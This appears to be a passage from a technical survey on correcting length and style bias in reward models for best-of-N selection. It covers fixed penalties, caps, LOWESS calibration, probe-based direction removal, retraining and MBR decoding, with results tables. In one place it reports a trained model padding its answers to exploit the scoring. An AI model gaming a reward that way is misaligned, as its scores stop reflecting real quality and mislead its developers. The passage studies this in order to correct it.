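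In the five-answer example, the reward model adds 0.005 points per token, so a penalty of 0.005 per token removes the bias exactly. With a penalty of 0.0005, E still scores highest, and with a penalty of 0.02, A does.

| Answer | α = 0.0005 | α = 0.005 | α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.23 | 1.00 | **0.25** |
| B | 2.54 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| C | 3.90 | **3.00** | 0.00 |
| D | 4.08 | 2.50 | −2.75 |
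| E | **4.20** | 1.50 | −7.50 |

C wins for any α between about 0.0017 and 0.0175, a tenfold range. The range is wide because C is clearly better than the other candidates. When the best candidates are close in quality, a much smaller error in α can change the winner.

### Choosing the size of the penalty

The right α depends on the scale of the reward model's rewards. One model may separate good answers from bad by a fraction of a point, and another by several points. If a second model gave the same five answers rewards ten times as large, a penalty of 0.005 would have the same effect as 0.0005 on the original scale, and E would win. If its rewards were a quarter as large, the same penalty would act like 0.02, and A would win.

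The joint-normal model used earlier gives a starting value. Let σ_r be the standard deviation of the rewards for one prompt, σ that of the lengths, and ρ the within-prompt correlation. The penalty that makes the corrected score uncorrelated with length is

α₀ = ρ · σ_r / σ.

If reward and length have a correlation of ρ = 0.3 and standard deviations of σ_r = 1 point and σ = 100 tokens, the penalty α₀ that removes the correlation is 0.003 points per token. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) measured ρ on 2,000 prompts and found an average of 0.19 for the reward model UltraRM-13B and 0.06 for a newer one. Even with identical reward scales, UltraRM-13B would need about three times the penalty of the newer model.

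α₀ also depends on the spread of lengths. If σ were 400 tokens instead of 100, with ρ and σ_r unchanged, α₀ would fall to 0.00075. Keeping the old value of 0.003 would change the correlation from +0.3 to −0.69, and best-of-N would then choose answers much shorter than average.

If a reward model added the same bonus for every token, α would not need to change with the spread of lengths, because ρ would rise as that spread grew. But the curve Zhao and colleagues fitted flattens beyond about 100 tokens, so a penalty tuned on one-paragraph answers would subtract too much from the score of an answer several pages long. Fitted corrections address this by estimating a curve instead of a single penalty per token.

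Another way to set α is to choose a target length and adjust the penalty until the selected answers reach it on average. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, did something similar when building training pairs. They drew several answers per prompt and ranked them by DPO implicit reward. The top answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the bottom ones. They used random search to find the α that brought this difference closest to zero. The result was 0.023 per character, which made the top answers 21 characters shorter than the bottom ones on average. For best-of-N, the natural target would be the average length of a random candidate.

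Matching that target and using the formula for α₀ both assume that longer candidates are no better on average than shorter ones. If they are somewhat better, both methods set the penalty too high.

Translation researchers have a better target for length because they have human translations. Murray and Chiang tuned their per-word reward by raising it when the outputs were shorter than the human translations and lowering it when they were longer. The best value ranged from about 0.35 to 1.20 across their language pairs. It also changed with beam width, falling from 0.716 to 0.562 for Russian–English as the beam widened from 10 to 1,000.

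This suggests tuning α with the same number of candidates, N, that the system will use. The best α is the same for every N under the joint-normal model, but it may depend on N when the bias is curved, because a larger N selects answers from a different part of the curve.

### What a fixed penalty achieves

Huang and colleagues compared their fitted corrections with a penalty of 0.001 points per character, the same for every reward model. On RewardBench, the penalty reduced the mean absolute correlation between reward and length across 33 models from 0.293 to 0.209.

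This average hides both undercorrection and overcorrection. The penalty reversed none of the benchmark choices made by some models that strongly preferred long answers, while other models came to prefer short ones. The average uses absolute values, so a model whose correlation moved from +0.3 to −0.2 would count as an improvement. The correlations are also pooled over prompts, so they are a poor measure of drift.

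The penalty raised accuracy on RewardBench. But always choosing the shorter answer is right for 60% of the pairs in that benchmark, and for about 90% in its Chat Hard subset, so almost any push towards short answers can improve the score there, even if it goes too far.

In another test, Huang and colleagues had eight reward models rank 184 language models by their AlpacaEval answers, then compared these rankings with those from GPT-4 and human voters. The penalty usually improved the agreement, but it worsened one reward model's ranking and made no difference for Eurus-RM-7b. The researchers attribute this to differences in reward scale. Even with the penalty, Eurus-RM-7b had a gameability of 37.8%, compared with 12.1% to 23.4% for the other seven. The penalty also had no effect on most of the DPO-based models they tested, whose implicit rewards are usually large in absolute value. This fits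 with Chen and colleagues needing a penalty of 0.023, which is 23 times as large as the one Huang and colleagues used.

The penalty helped less with these rankings than on RewardBench, and a likely reason is that the paired answers differ more in length. About 60% of the answer pairs in RewardBench differ by less than 600 characters, compared with fewer than 40% in the AlpacaEval test. At 0.001 points per character, the penalty shifts more than half of the AlpacaEval comparisons by at least 0.6 points.

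Zhao and colleagues tested a simple length penalty in best-of-N with eight candidates per prompt. GPT-4 compared the selected answers with ordinary answers from the fine-tuned model that all the methods shared.

| Reward model built on | Penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 68.3% | 73.8% | 638 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 69.2% | 74.5% | 620 |
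| Gemma2-9B | No | 62.9% | 65.8% | 756 |
| Gemma2-9B | Yes | 62.7% | 65.6% | 712 |

The penalty shortened the selected answers by 3% and 6% and barely changed the win rates. The one-point gain for Qwen is doubtful, because another table in the same paper lists the length-controlled win rate without a penalty as 69.25%, slightly above the penalised figure.

On pairs of answers with known human preferences, the same penalty raised the Gemma model's accuracy from 47.6% to 51.8% when people had preferred the shorter answer, and lowered it from 80.9% to 79.4% when they had preferred the longer one. This narrowed the gap between the two accuracies, but it was still nearly 28 points. A reward model that Zhao and colleagues had retrained to remove length bias had a gap of less than 3 points. In best-of-8, it selected answers averaging 534 characters, with a length-controlled win rate of 66.7%. The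 fixed penalty was probably too weak for these models, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how well a tuned penalty would work.

### Caps and length bands

A hard cap discards every candidate above a maximum length and then applies best-of-N to the rest. It needs no adjustment for the reward model's scale because it never combines reward and length in one number. In the five-answer example, a cap of 150 tokens returns B, any cap from 200 to 349 returns C, and a cap of 400 returns D.

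A length cap does not change the reward model's preference for longer answers among those under the cap, so with many candidates, best-of-N will tend to return answers just under it. If every candidate exceeds the cap, the rule needs a fallback, such as returning the shortest.

Choosing within a narrow band of lengths removes more of the bias, because the remaining candidates hardly differ in length. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* tested an extreme version of this in machine translation by restricting exact search to translations of the same length as the beam-search output. Unrestricted exact search had favoured translations that were far too short. With the restriction, it did about as well as beam search but no better.

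A band leaves best-of-N with fewer candidates. Suppose lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 tokens. A band within 25 tokens of the average keeps about 20% of the candidates, or roughly 3 out of 16. The expected reward of the best of 3 is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean reward, compared with 1.77 for the best of 16, so the band loses about half the gain from selection. Widening it to 50 tokens on each side keeps about 6 candidates and raises the expected reward to 1.27 standard deviations above the mean.

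*reWordBench* (2025) used length matching to evaluate reward models, not to select answers. It compared answers chosen by two reward models only where their lengths differed by no more than 3 tokens, which left 100 to 250 samples, depending on the setting. A deployed system could not discard the other prompts this way, because it has to answer all of them.

A soft cap applies no penalty up to a threshold and a growing penalty above it. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) used one in reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train the language model instead of to rerank its answers. Responses of up to 2,000 tokens had no penalty, and the penalty then rose to about 0.1 at 5,000 tokens and at most 0.2 beyond. In best-of-N, a soft cap can't push the choice towards ever shorter answers, because it doesn't change the ranking of answers below the threshold.

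*How2Everything* (2026) used a length band in reinforcement learning for models that write how-to instructions. Answers close to the length of a reference answer earned an extra reward, which fell exponentially outside the band. Without this reward, an 8-billion-parameter model's answers grew to 1.53 times the reference length and scored 67.0 on the paper's benchmark, compared with 48.6 when the reward kept them at the reference length. The paper attributes the higher score to padding that exploited the scoring. That may be right, but the scores alone can't show how much of the 18-point difference came from useful detail.

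### Prompts that need a long answer

All these rules count length against an answer, but some prompts need long answers. Suppose a second prompt asks for complete instructions for a complicated repair. Its five candidates have the same lengths as before, but their true quality rises with length: 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.5 and 4.0. The reward model again adds 0.005 points per token. The table shows which answer each rule returns, with its true quality in brackets.

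| Rule | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain best-of-N | E (1.5) | E (4.0) |
| Reward divided by length | A (1.0) | A (0.5) |
| Penalty of 0.005 per token | C (3.0) | E (4.0) |
| Penalty of 0.015 per token | C (3.0) | A (0.5) |
| Hard cap at 300 tokens | C (3.0) | C (1.5) |
| Penalty of 0.01 per token above 300 | C (3.0) | E (4.0) |

A penalty of 0.015 selects the best answer to the first prompt but the worst answer to the second. Tuning α only on prompts like the first would not reveal this problem. The hard cap loses 2.5 points on the second prompt because it excludes E regardless of its reward. The soft cap selects the best answer to both prompts because E's lead exceeds the penalty for its extra tokens, though a steeper penalty above the threshold would also prevent E from being selected.

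Zhao and colleagues point out that real users sometimes explicitly ask for long, detailed answers. *RLHF Workflow*, the source of the penalty that Huang and colleagues used, found a similar trade-off in training. A language model trained on answers ranked by penalised rewards wrote shorter answers and had a better length-controlled win rate, but did worse on Chat-Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts.

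Setting the cap relative to the median length of each prompt's candidates would help when the reference model writes longer answers to demanding prompts. It would make no difference in this example, because both prompts have candidates of the same lengths. Telling the two prompts apart requires information about the task in each prompt, which neither the reward nor the token count reliably provides.

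## Estimating the bias and removing it from the scores

Huang and colleagues proposed post-hoc reward calibration, which replaces a hand-set penalty per token with a correction estimated from answers that the reward model has already scored. The correction can follow a curve instead of a straight line. The method needs no human labels and leaves the reward model unchanged.

### Splitting the reward in two

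The method treats each reward as a sum of two parts:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(c(y)).

The reward model's score is the sum of a calibrated reward r* and a bias b. The bias depends only on c(y), a characteristic of the answer that a program can measure, such as its length in characters. Only the sum is observable, so separating r* from b requires assumptions.

Huang and colleagues make three. The most important is independence: for any two lengths c₁ and c₂, answers of those lengths have the same calibrated reward on average,

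E[ r*(x₁, y₁) − r*(x₂, y₂) | c(y₁) = c₁, c(y₂) = c₂ ] = 0.

A particular long answer can still be much better than a particular short one. The method also assumes that there are plenty of scored answers near every length, and that the bias changes slowly with length. Formally, the bias is Lipschitz continuous, which means that for some constant K, the biases at two lengths never differ by more than K times the difference in length.

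If independence holds, the average reward at a given length equals the bias at that length plus a constant, and the constant cancels when the method compares two answers. The other two assumptions allow the method to use answers of nearly the same length when few have exactly that length.

### Local averages and local regression

The simplest version subtracts from each answer's reward the average reward of all answers within a certain number of characters of its length. Suppose answers of around 400 characters have an average reward of 1.2, and answers of around 1,200 characters an average of 2.0. The estimated bias between the two lengths is 0.8 points. A 1,200-character answer that scored 0.5 points higher than a 400-character one therefore scores 0.3 points lower after the correction.

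A narrow neighbourhood contains few answers and gives a noisy average, while a wide one mixes lengths with different biases. Huang and colleagues set the width to the average length difference between paired answers, and made no correction where a neighbourhood held fewer than ten answers. Averages are also inaccurate at the ends of the range. All the neighbours of the longest answer are shorter, so their average understates the bias if reward rises with length. In one case, the averaging version cut the RewardBench score of Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, a model scored by its DPO implicit reward, from 71.5 to 49.9.

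The preferred version fits a short straight line around each length. It uses LOWESS (locally estimated scatterplot smoothing), a standard statistical procedure:

1. For an answer of length L, take the nearest fraction f of all scored answers, and let D be the distance in length to the farthest of them.
2. Give each of these answers the weight (1 − (distance/D)³)³. An answer halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.67, and one nine tenths of the way gets 0.02.
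3. Fit a straight line to the rewards with these weights, and read off its value at L.
4. After doing this for every answer, compute each answer's residual e, which is its reward minus the fitted value. Multiply its weight by (1 − (e/6s)²)², where s is the median absolute residual, or by zero if the residual is larger than 6s. This keeps outliers from bending the curve.
5. Refit with the new weights, repeating steps 4 and 5 a few times.
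6. Subtract the final fitted value from the reward.

Huang and colleagues used f = 1/3 on datasets of at least 150,000 scored answers and f = 0.9 on the 5,970 answers in RewardBench. The choice of f made little difference on RewardBench, where the mean gain stayed between 2.68 and 2.96 points for any f from 0.1 to 1. Correcting 300,000 rewards took 30 seconds on a single CPU, and a few hundred scored answers were enough for a useful correction. In a best-of-N system, a developer could fit the curve once on past answers and look up the correction for each new candidate.

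### Results on reward benchmarks

Across 33 reward models, the regression alone raised the RewardBench score by an average of 2.93 points. It lowered the scores of five models, by at most about one point. Running the regression on top of the penalty of 0.001 points per character gave a mean gain of 3.11 points, the figure reported in the paper's abstract.

In theory, subtracting a linear penalty before the local regression should not change the final scores. Local regression reproduces straight lines exactly, so the fitted curve shifts by the same amount as the scores. The difference between 2.93 and 3.11 therefore probably comes from an implementation detail. The discrepancy is larger in the gameability test, where the value for internlm2-7b-reward was 9.0% with the regression alone and 25.6% with the combination. The figures for the regression alone are safer to rely on.

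The regression alone also reduced the mean absolute correlation between reward and length on RewardBench from 0.293 to 0.023, a much larger reduction than the fixed penalty achieved. However, these figures are pooled across prompts.

Huang and colleagues also tried multiplying the fitted correction by a constant γ before subtracting it. The best value on RewardBench was 1.4. By the method's own standard this overcorrects, since γ = 1 already brings the correlation close to zero. RewardBench favours short answers, so part of the gain at γ = 1 probably also comes from that imbalance.

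The gameability results don't depend on which answers in RewardBench are short. For the eight biased reward models, the regression reduced gameability to between 9.0% and 11.8%, lower than the fixed penalty achieved for any of them. The regression used the same settings for all eight, which supports the claim that it adapts to each model's reward scale. It also changed few choices for reward models that already had little length bias.

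Shinoda and colleagues later tested the regression on RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each reward model picked the better answer.

| Reward model | Correction | Better answer has richer style | Styles match | Better answer has plainer style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
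| FsfairX | Regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM | Regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |

The correction nearly removed GRM's bias, reducing the gap between the two kinds of conflict from 41 points to less than 3. It reversed FsfairX's bias. FsfairX went from being 39 points more accurate when the better answer had the richer style to being 20 points less accurate. Its overall accuracy stayed the same, so that number alone would not have revealed the reversal.

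### Calibrating for markdown

The same procedure works for any characteristic that a program can count. Huang and colleagues applied it to markdown, the notation that language models use for formatting, and defined c(y) as the total number of headers, lists and bold phrases. The mean gain on RewardBench was 1.86 points.

They then fitted length and markdown together, rescaling both characteristics and using them to measure the distance between answers. The gain was 2.58 points, less than the 2.93 from length alone. They suggest this is because the characteristics overlap and the distance measure weights them equally.

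Formatting counts also fit the assumptions less well than lengths do. Many answers have no markdown, and the reward may jump between having none and having some, a jump that a slowly changing curve would smooth over. Adding the three counts treats one header like one bold phrase, although they may affect the reward differently. Huang and colleagues measured only the markdown version's accuracy on RewardBench, so its effect on formatting drift in best-of-N is unknown.

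### When longer answers really are better

The regression can't distinguish a reward model that overrates long answers from one that correctly scores them higher because they are better. In both cases the average reward rises with length, and the method subtracts the whole rise.

The five hypothetical answers from the first section show when this matters. The reward again equals true quality plus 0.005 points per token. With only five answers, a straight line can replace LOWESS, and the corrected score is the reward minus the line's slope times the length. True quality peaks at a medium length in the first case, as before, and rises steadily with length in the second.

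| Answer | Length (tokens) | Quality, case 1 | Reward | Corrected | Quality, case 2 | Reward | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| B | 120 | 2.0 | 2.60 | 1.98 | 1.5 | 2.10 | 1.08 |
| C | 200 | 3.0 | 4.00 | **2.97** | 2.0 | 3.00 | **1.30** |
| D | 350 | 2.5 | 4.25 | 2.45 | 2.5 | 4.25 | 1.28 |
| E | 600 | 1.5 | 4.50 | 1.42 | 3.0 | 6.00 | 0.91 |

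In the first case, the fitted slope is 0.0051 points per token, close to the true bias of 0.005, and the correction rightly picks C. In the second case, the slope is 0.0085. The extra 0.0035 comes from true quality, and the correction removes it along with the bias. The correction again picks C, which has a quality of 2, and ranks E fourth. E is the best answer, with a quality of 3, and plain best-of-N would have returned it.

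With a strength constant of 0.8, the correction would select the best answer in both cases. With 1.4, the value that worked best on RewardBench, it would select B in the second case, even though B's quality is only 1.5. But we can't tell from the rewards and lengths which value is right. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that independence can fail for some sets of instructions, such as when every prompt asks for the most concise answer possible, and they offer γ as a way to use outside knowledge about the prompts.

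The second case is extreme because length and quality have a correlation of 0.96. Under the joint-normal model, a correction that removes every linear effect of length keeps √(1 − k²) of the quality gain from an unbiased score, where k is the correlation between quality and length. That is 99.5% for k = 0.1 and 87% for k = 0.5. The average loss is therefore small when quality depends only weakly on length, but most of it occurs on prompts that need a long answer.

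Ordinary test sets may fail to show this kind of damage. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that a successful correction, an overcorrection and a shift to some other bias can all produce identical results on every score computed on a fixed test set, including ranking accuracy and win rate, even if the tester knows the true reward. The outcomes differ only once something optimises against the corrected reward. In the paper's training experiment, a length penalty shortened a language model's answers, as intended, but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

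### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Calibration works from the outside, using only the score and the length. *One Bias After Another* describes a correction inside the reward model. Before it produces a score, a reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. In most reward models a final layer then computes the score as a weighted sum of these numbers,

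r = w · h + constant,

where h is the hidden state and w holds the weights. If length corresponds to a particular direction in the space of hidden states, deleting that direction should remove the effect of length on the score.

To find the direction, the researchers collect hidden states for long answers and for short answers, average each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is a difference-of-means probe p. They then project the hidden state of every new answer onto the space at right angles to p:

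h′ = h − (p · h) p.

If the final layer is linear with weights w, removing the length direction p from the answer's hidden state h changes the reward by −(w · p)(p · h). The size of the correction depends on how strongly the hidden state points along the length direction (p · h) and how much weight the final layer gives that direction (w · p). If the reward doesn't depend on the length direction, w · p is zero and the reward stays the same.

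The examples used to fit the probe have to differ in length and little else. For example, a reward model might have only two hidden numbers, one for length and one for content, and a reward of 0.5 × length + 1 × content. A long answer with the values (4, 1) scores 3.0 and beats a better short answer with the values (1, 2), which scores 2.5. If the probe points exactly along length, removing its direction leaves only the content scores of 1 and 2, so the short answer wins. But if the long examples also had more content than the short ones, the probe might point along (0.8, 0.6). Removing that direction leaves a reward of −0.3 × length + 0.4 × content, which penalises length and has less than half the original weight on content.

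For mathematics, the researchers used pairs of correct solutions to the same GSM8K problem, one concise and one padded to two or three times the length. Because both solutions are correct, the pairs mostly hold quality constant. However, the padded versions contain extra explanation, so the solutions differ in more than length.

### Reward models that penalise verbosity

The table shows how often each of five reward models preferred the correct solution to the wrong one in the GSM8K test described earlier.

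| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, after removing the length direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, has the usual bias toward longer text, which explains its 84% accuracy on padded solutions. On concise solutions it does no better than chance. Removing the length direction brings its accuracy back to about chance, as expected for a model that can't judge these problems.

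The four newer models have the opposite bias. Padding a correct solution makes them more likely to prefer a wrong one, by 25 percentage points for AllenAI-Llama-8B. *One Bias After Another* attributes this to training data that developers curated to discourage verbosity. Removing the length direction recovers most of the lost accuracy for three of these models, while the small gain for Skywork-Llama-8B is not statistically significant. Accuracy on concise solutions changes by less than one point for all four.

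A reward model can favour longer answers on some tasks and penalise them on others. Skywork-Llama-8B penalises padded answers to mathematics problems but favours longer answers to the general instructions in AlpacaEval. A fixed length penalty would reduce its bias on those instructions but worsen it on mathematics.

The same is true of a probe taken from one kind of task and used on another. The researchers applied the GSM8K probe to RewardBench 2, a broader set of prompts. DeBERTa's correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, but AllenAI-Llama-8B's rose from 0.37 to 0.44, because the probe was offsetting a penalty on verbosity that the model did not apply in the same way to these prompts.

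Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers call the lower score statistically non-inferior to the original, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points. That margin is about equal to the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, so a reward model could drop several places and still pass the test.

### Tests with 64 candidates

In the test closest to real use, the corrected reward models chose among 64 candidates per prompt, all written by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For AlpacaEval, the researchers built new probes from 293 prompts by contrasting the two longest candidates for each prompt with the two shortest. They fitted Huang and colleagues' regression on the same prompts and tested both corrections on 512 others. The win rates in the table are length-controlled and compare each correction's choices with those of the uncorrected reward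 model, so 50% means no improvement.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | With probe removal | With regression | Win rate, probe removal | Win rate, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
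| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Probe removal reduced the mean absolute correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved the win rate for four of the five reward models. If the standard deviation is again 100 tokens, the earlier formula puts the extra length at about 8 tokens, down from about 23. The regression did worse on both measures. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the same formula gives answers 21 tokens longer than average without a correction and 53 tokens shorter than average with the regression.

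Probe removal made AllenAI-Llama-8B clearly worse. This model was the only one of the five that had favoured shorter candidates, so the correction pushed its choices towards longer ones. The correction may have hurt because longer answers from such a small language model tend to be worse, which would partly justify the original preference for short ones. Removing the correlation would then also remove useful information, as in the second case of the five-answer example.

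On GSM8K, probe removal raised the mean accuracy of best-of-64 from 62.1% to 62.8%, while the regression lowered it to 61.2%. Almost all of the gain comes from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four reward models changed by at most 0.2 points, far less than the sampling error on 807 questions. Most of the regression's loss comes from AllenAI-Llama-8B, which fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Probe removal therefore helped one strongly biased reward model and did no measurable harm to the others, which had little length bias to remove on this task.

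The comparison doesn't settle whether probes are better than regression in general, because the AlpacaEval probes contrast long and short answers to the same prompt, while the regression pools all prompts. Fitting the regression within prompts would remove this disadvantage, but the paper doesn't report testing this. Either way, the regression needs only scores and lengths, while probe removal requires access to the reward model's hidden states, so a developer who gets scores from a commercial service can't use the probe method.

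### Other edits to a trained reward model

The probe method also works on some biases that token counts can't detect. Reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. In *One Bias After Another*, prefacing a correct answer with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" reduced the accuracy of the five models by 22.6 points on average. Removing the corresponding direction left an effect of less than 2 points, positive or negative, in four of them, and DeBERTa ended up slightly favouring hedged answers.

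Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons instead. They find neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then fix each of these neurons at its median activity, so it no longer varies between answers. This changes less than 2% of the neurons. On RM-Bench, the edit avoided the reversal that the regression caused, but mainly because it had so little effect. When the better answer had the plainer style, accuracy went from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX and from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM.

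*SteerRM* (2026) reports a larger effect on the same kind of pair, with an average gain of 7.3 points across six reward models and no loss of overall accuracy. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method compares pairs of answers that differ in formatting to find the features that respond to style, then suppresses them. *SteerRM* attributes the weak results of direct neuron edits to the fact that a single neuron usually helps represent several things, so suppressing it also removes useful signals.

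All these methods require someone to name the bias first. *BiasReducer* prepares edits to the final layer's weights for several attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy. Each edit changes the scores as much as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preferences within a fixed limit. For a new set of answers, which need no labels, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward varies with them and how much each edit would change the scores, then applies the edits for the top few.

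On a test set of human comparisons in which style and preference conflict, this raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 33% to about 51%, which is still close to chance. Because the set contains only conflicts, it can't reveal an overcorrection like the one in FsfairX, although the accuracy budget offers some protection against that. In a best-of-N test, the edits reduced unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy, and an independent judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the answers comparable in quality.

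### Sensitivity to particular models' writing styles

Reward models may also favour answers that read like the work of a particular language model. *One Bias After Another* measures this with ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each model m, the researchers compute how probable an answer is under m and compare that with the other nine:

Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(x, y) − median of s_k(x, y) over the other nine models k,

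where s_m is the log-probability of the answer under m, divided by its number of bytes. A high value means that the answer is more typical of m than of the other models. Subtracting the median removes the effect of plain, predictable text, which all ten models find probable.

Across 4,800 answers by 24 language models, the rank correlation between reward and this measure averaged only 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value, depending on the reward model. But all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, and DeBERTa gave lower scores to text typical of Gemma-2-9b-it, with a correlation of −0.23. The researchers suspect that reward models learn these preferences from training data written by the same families of language models. Another possible explanation is that answers resembling those of a stronger model are better.

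This sensitivity is harder to remove than length bias because the examples needed to correct it are hard to produce. A language model can pad an answer while keeping it correct, but rewriting an answer in the style of Qwen changes its vocabulary, structure and level of detail at once, and some of those changes affect quality. The relevant features probably also differ between prompts, since a model's style when answering coding questions has little in common with its style when giving advice. A single direction would then capture only part of the style, and removing it would also remove some information about quality.

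The direct evidence for this is weaker than the argument. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the hidden states to detect each bias, then removed the direction it had found and trained a second classifier. They measured performance by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For length, the first classifier scored between 0.84 and 1.00 and the second between 0.51 and 0.77. For model style, the ranges were 0.66 to 0.85 and 0.53 to 0.62. Style was harder to detect than length at first, but after one direction was removed, it was no more detectable than length. The paper does not report how removing a style direction affects the rewards.

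In ordinary best-of-N, all the candidates come from the same reference model, so they differ less in this respect than the answers in the study. The sensitivity matters more when a developer pools drafts from several language models, because the reward model may keep choosing drafts from the language model whose style it favours.

### Training the curve into the reward model

FiMi-RM, the method of Zhao and colleagues, also estimates the relation between length and reward, but uses it to retrain the reward model. Training begins with an ordinary, length-biased reward model. A small network with about 6,400 parameters then learns to predict the reward from length alone, which produces the curve described earlier. In the last stage, the reward model learns from preference pairs as before, with an added term that penalizes any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions.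 Training switches between the two networks every 8 steps, so the curve keeps up with the changing reward model.

In best-of-8 selection with a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, this correction raised the length-controlled win rate from 68.3% to 72.6% and shortened the selected answers from 638 to 543 characters. Accuracy on all preference pairs fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%. It fell by 7 points on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer and rose by 9 points on the others.

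The curve itself seems to contribute little. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the small network with a straight line, the win rate was 71.7%, and the difference from the network's result could easily be chance. With a polynomial, the win rate was 67.1%, lower than with no correction. Most of the benefit therefore appears to come from retraining against length. The paper compares FiMi-RM with a fixed penalty and with ODIN, which trains separate outputs for length and quality. It doesn't include post-hoc regression, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a correction at selection time could achieve.

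Retraining also relies on the independence assumption. The added term pushes the correlation towards zero whether or not longer answers deserve their higher scores. It also measures that correlation over training batches that mix different prompts. Zhao and colleagues themselves question whether human preferences are entirely independent of length.

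## Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding compares the candidates with one another and returns the one that agrees best with the rest. Unlike length penalties and fitted corrections, it doesn't use the reward model, so a bias in the reward model can't affect the choice. But the measure of agreement can have a length bias of its own.

### From expected loss to average similarity

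In decision theory, the Bayes risk of a choice is its expected loss when the true state of the world is uncertain. Goel and Byrne applied the idea to speech recognition in 2000, and Kumar and Byrne brought it to statistical machine translation in 2004. *Later-stage Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) gives the classical formula:

R(y) = Σ Δ(y, y′) · p(y′ | x).

Here p(y′ | x) is the probability the system assigns to translation y′, and Δ(y, y′) is the loss from returning y when y′ is the right answer. In translation, the loss is usually 1 minus the BLEU score between the two.

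The translation with the lowest risk can differ from the most probable one. Suppose a system gives an empty translation a probability of 4% and each of 32 slightly different good translations 3%. The empty translation is the most probable. Suppose also that any two good translations have a similarity of 0.8 and the empty one has a similarity of 0 to all of them. Each good translation then has an expected similarity of 0.77 and the empty one 0.04, so the good translations have a lower risk.

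Eikema and Aziz argued in 2020 that this situation is common. As Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, recount, they blamed many failures of translation systems on the search for the single most probable output and not on the model's probabilities. They proposed applying MBR to random samples from the model. A probable translation then turns up more often in the sample, so a plain average replaces the weighted sum:

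y* = the yᵢ with the largest (1/N) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ).

The utility u(yᵢ, yⱼ) measures how good candidate yᵢ would be if yⱼ were the correct answer. Because yⱼ stands in for a human-written reference, researchers call it a pseudo-reference. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw N candidates from the reference model.
2. Compute the utility of every candidate against every pseudo-reference, normally the same N answers.
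3. Average the N utilities of each candidate.
4. Return the candidate with the highest average.

Best-of-N with 64 candidates needs 64 reward scores, while MBR needs 64², or 4,096, comparisons. Skipping self-comparisons and using a symmetric utility reduces this to 2,016, but the number of comparisons still grows with the square of N.

### The most typical of five answers

The table gives assumed similarities between the five hypothetical answers from the first section. The averages leave out each answer's similarity to itself.

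| Answer | to A | to B | to C | to D | to E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.90 | – | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.90 | – | 0.95 | 0.50 | **0.80** |
| D | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | – | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| E | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | – | 0.40 |

MBR returns C, the best answer, without using any rewards. E has the highest reward but the lowest average similarity, because the other four answers have little in common with it. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura et al., 2024) describes the MBR choice as the medoid, the most central of the candidates. It also adds the average similarity to the reward to keep the choice close to the reference model.

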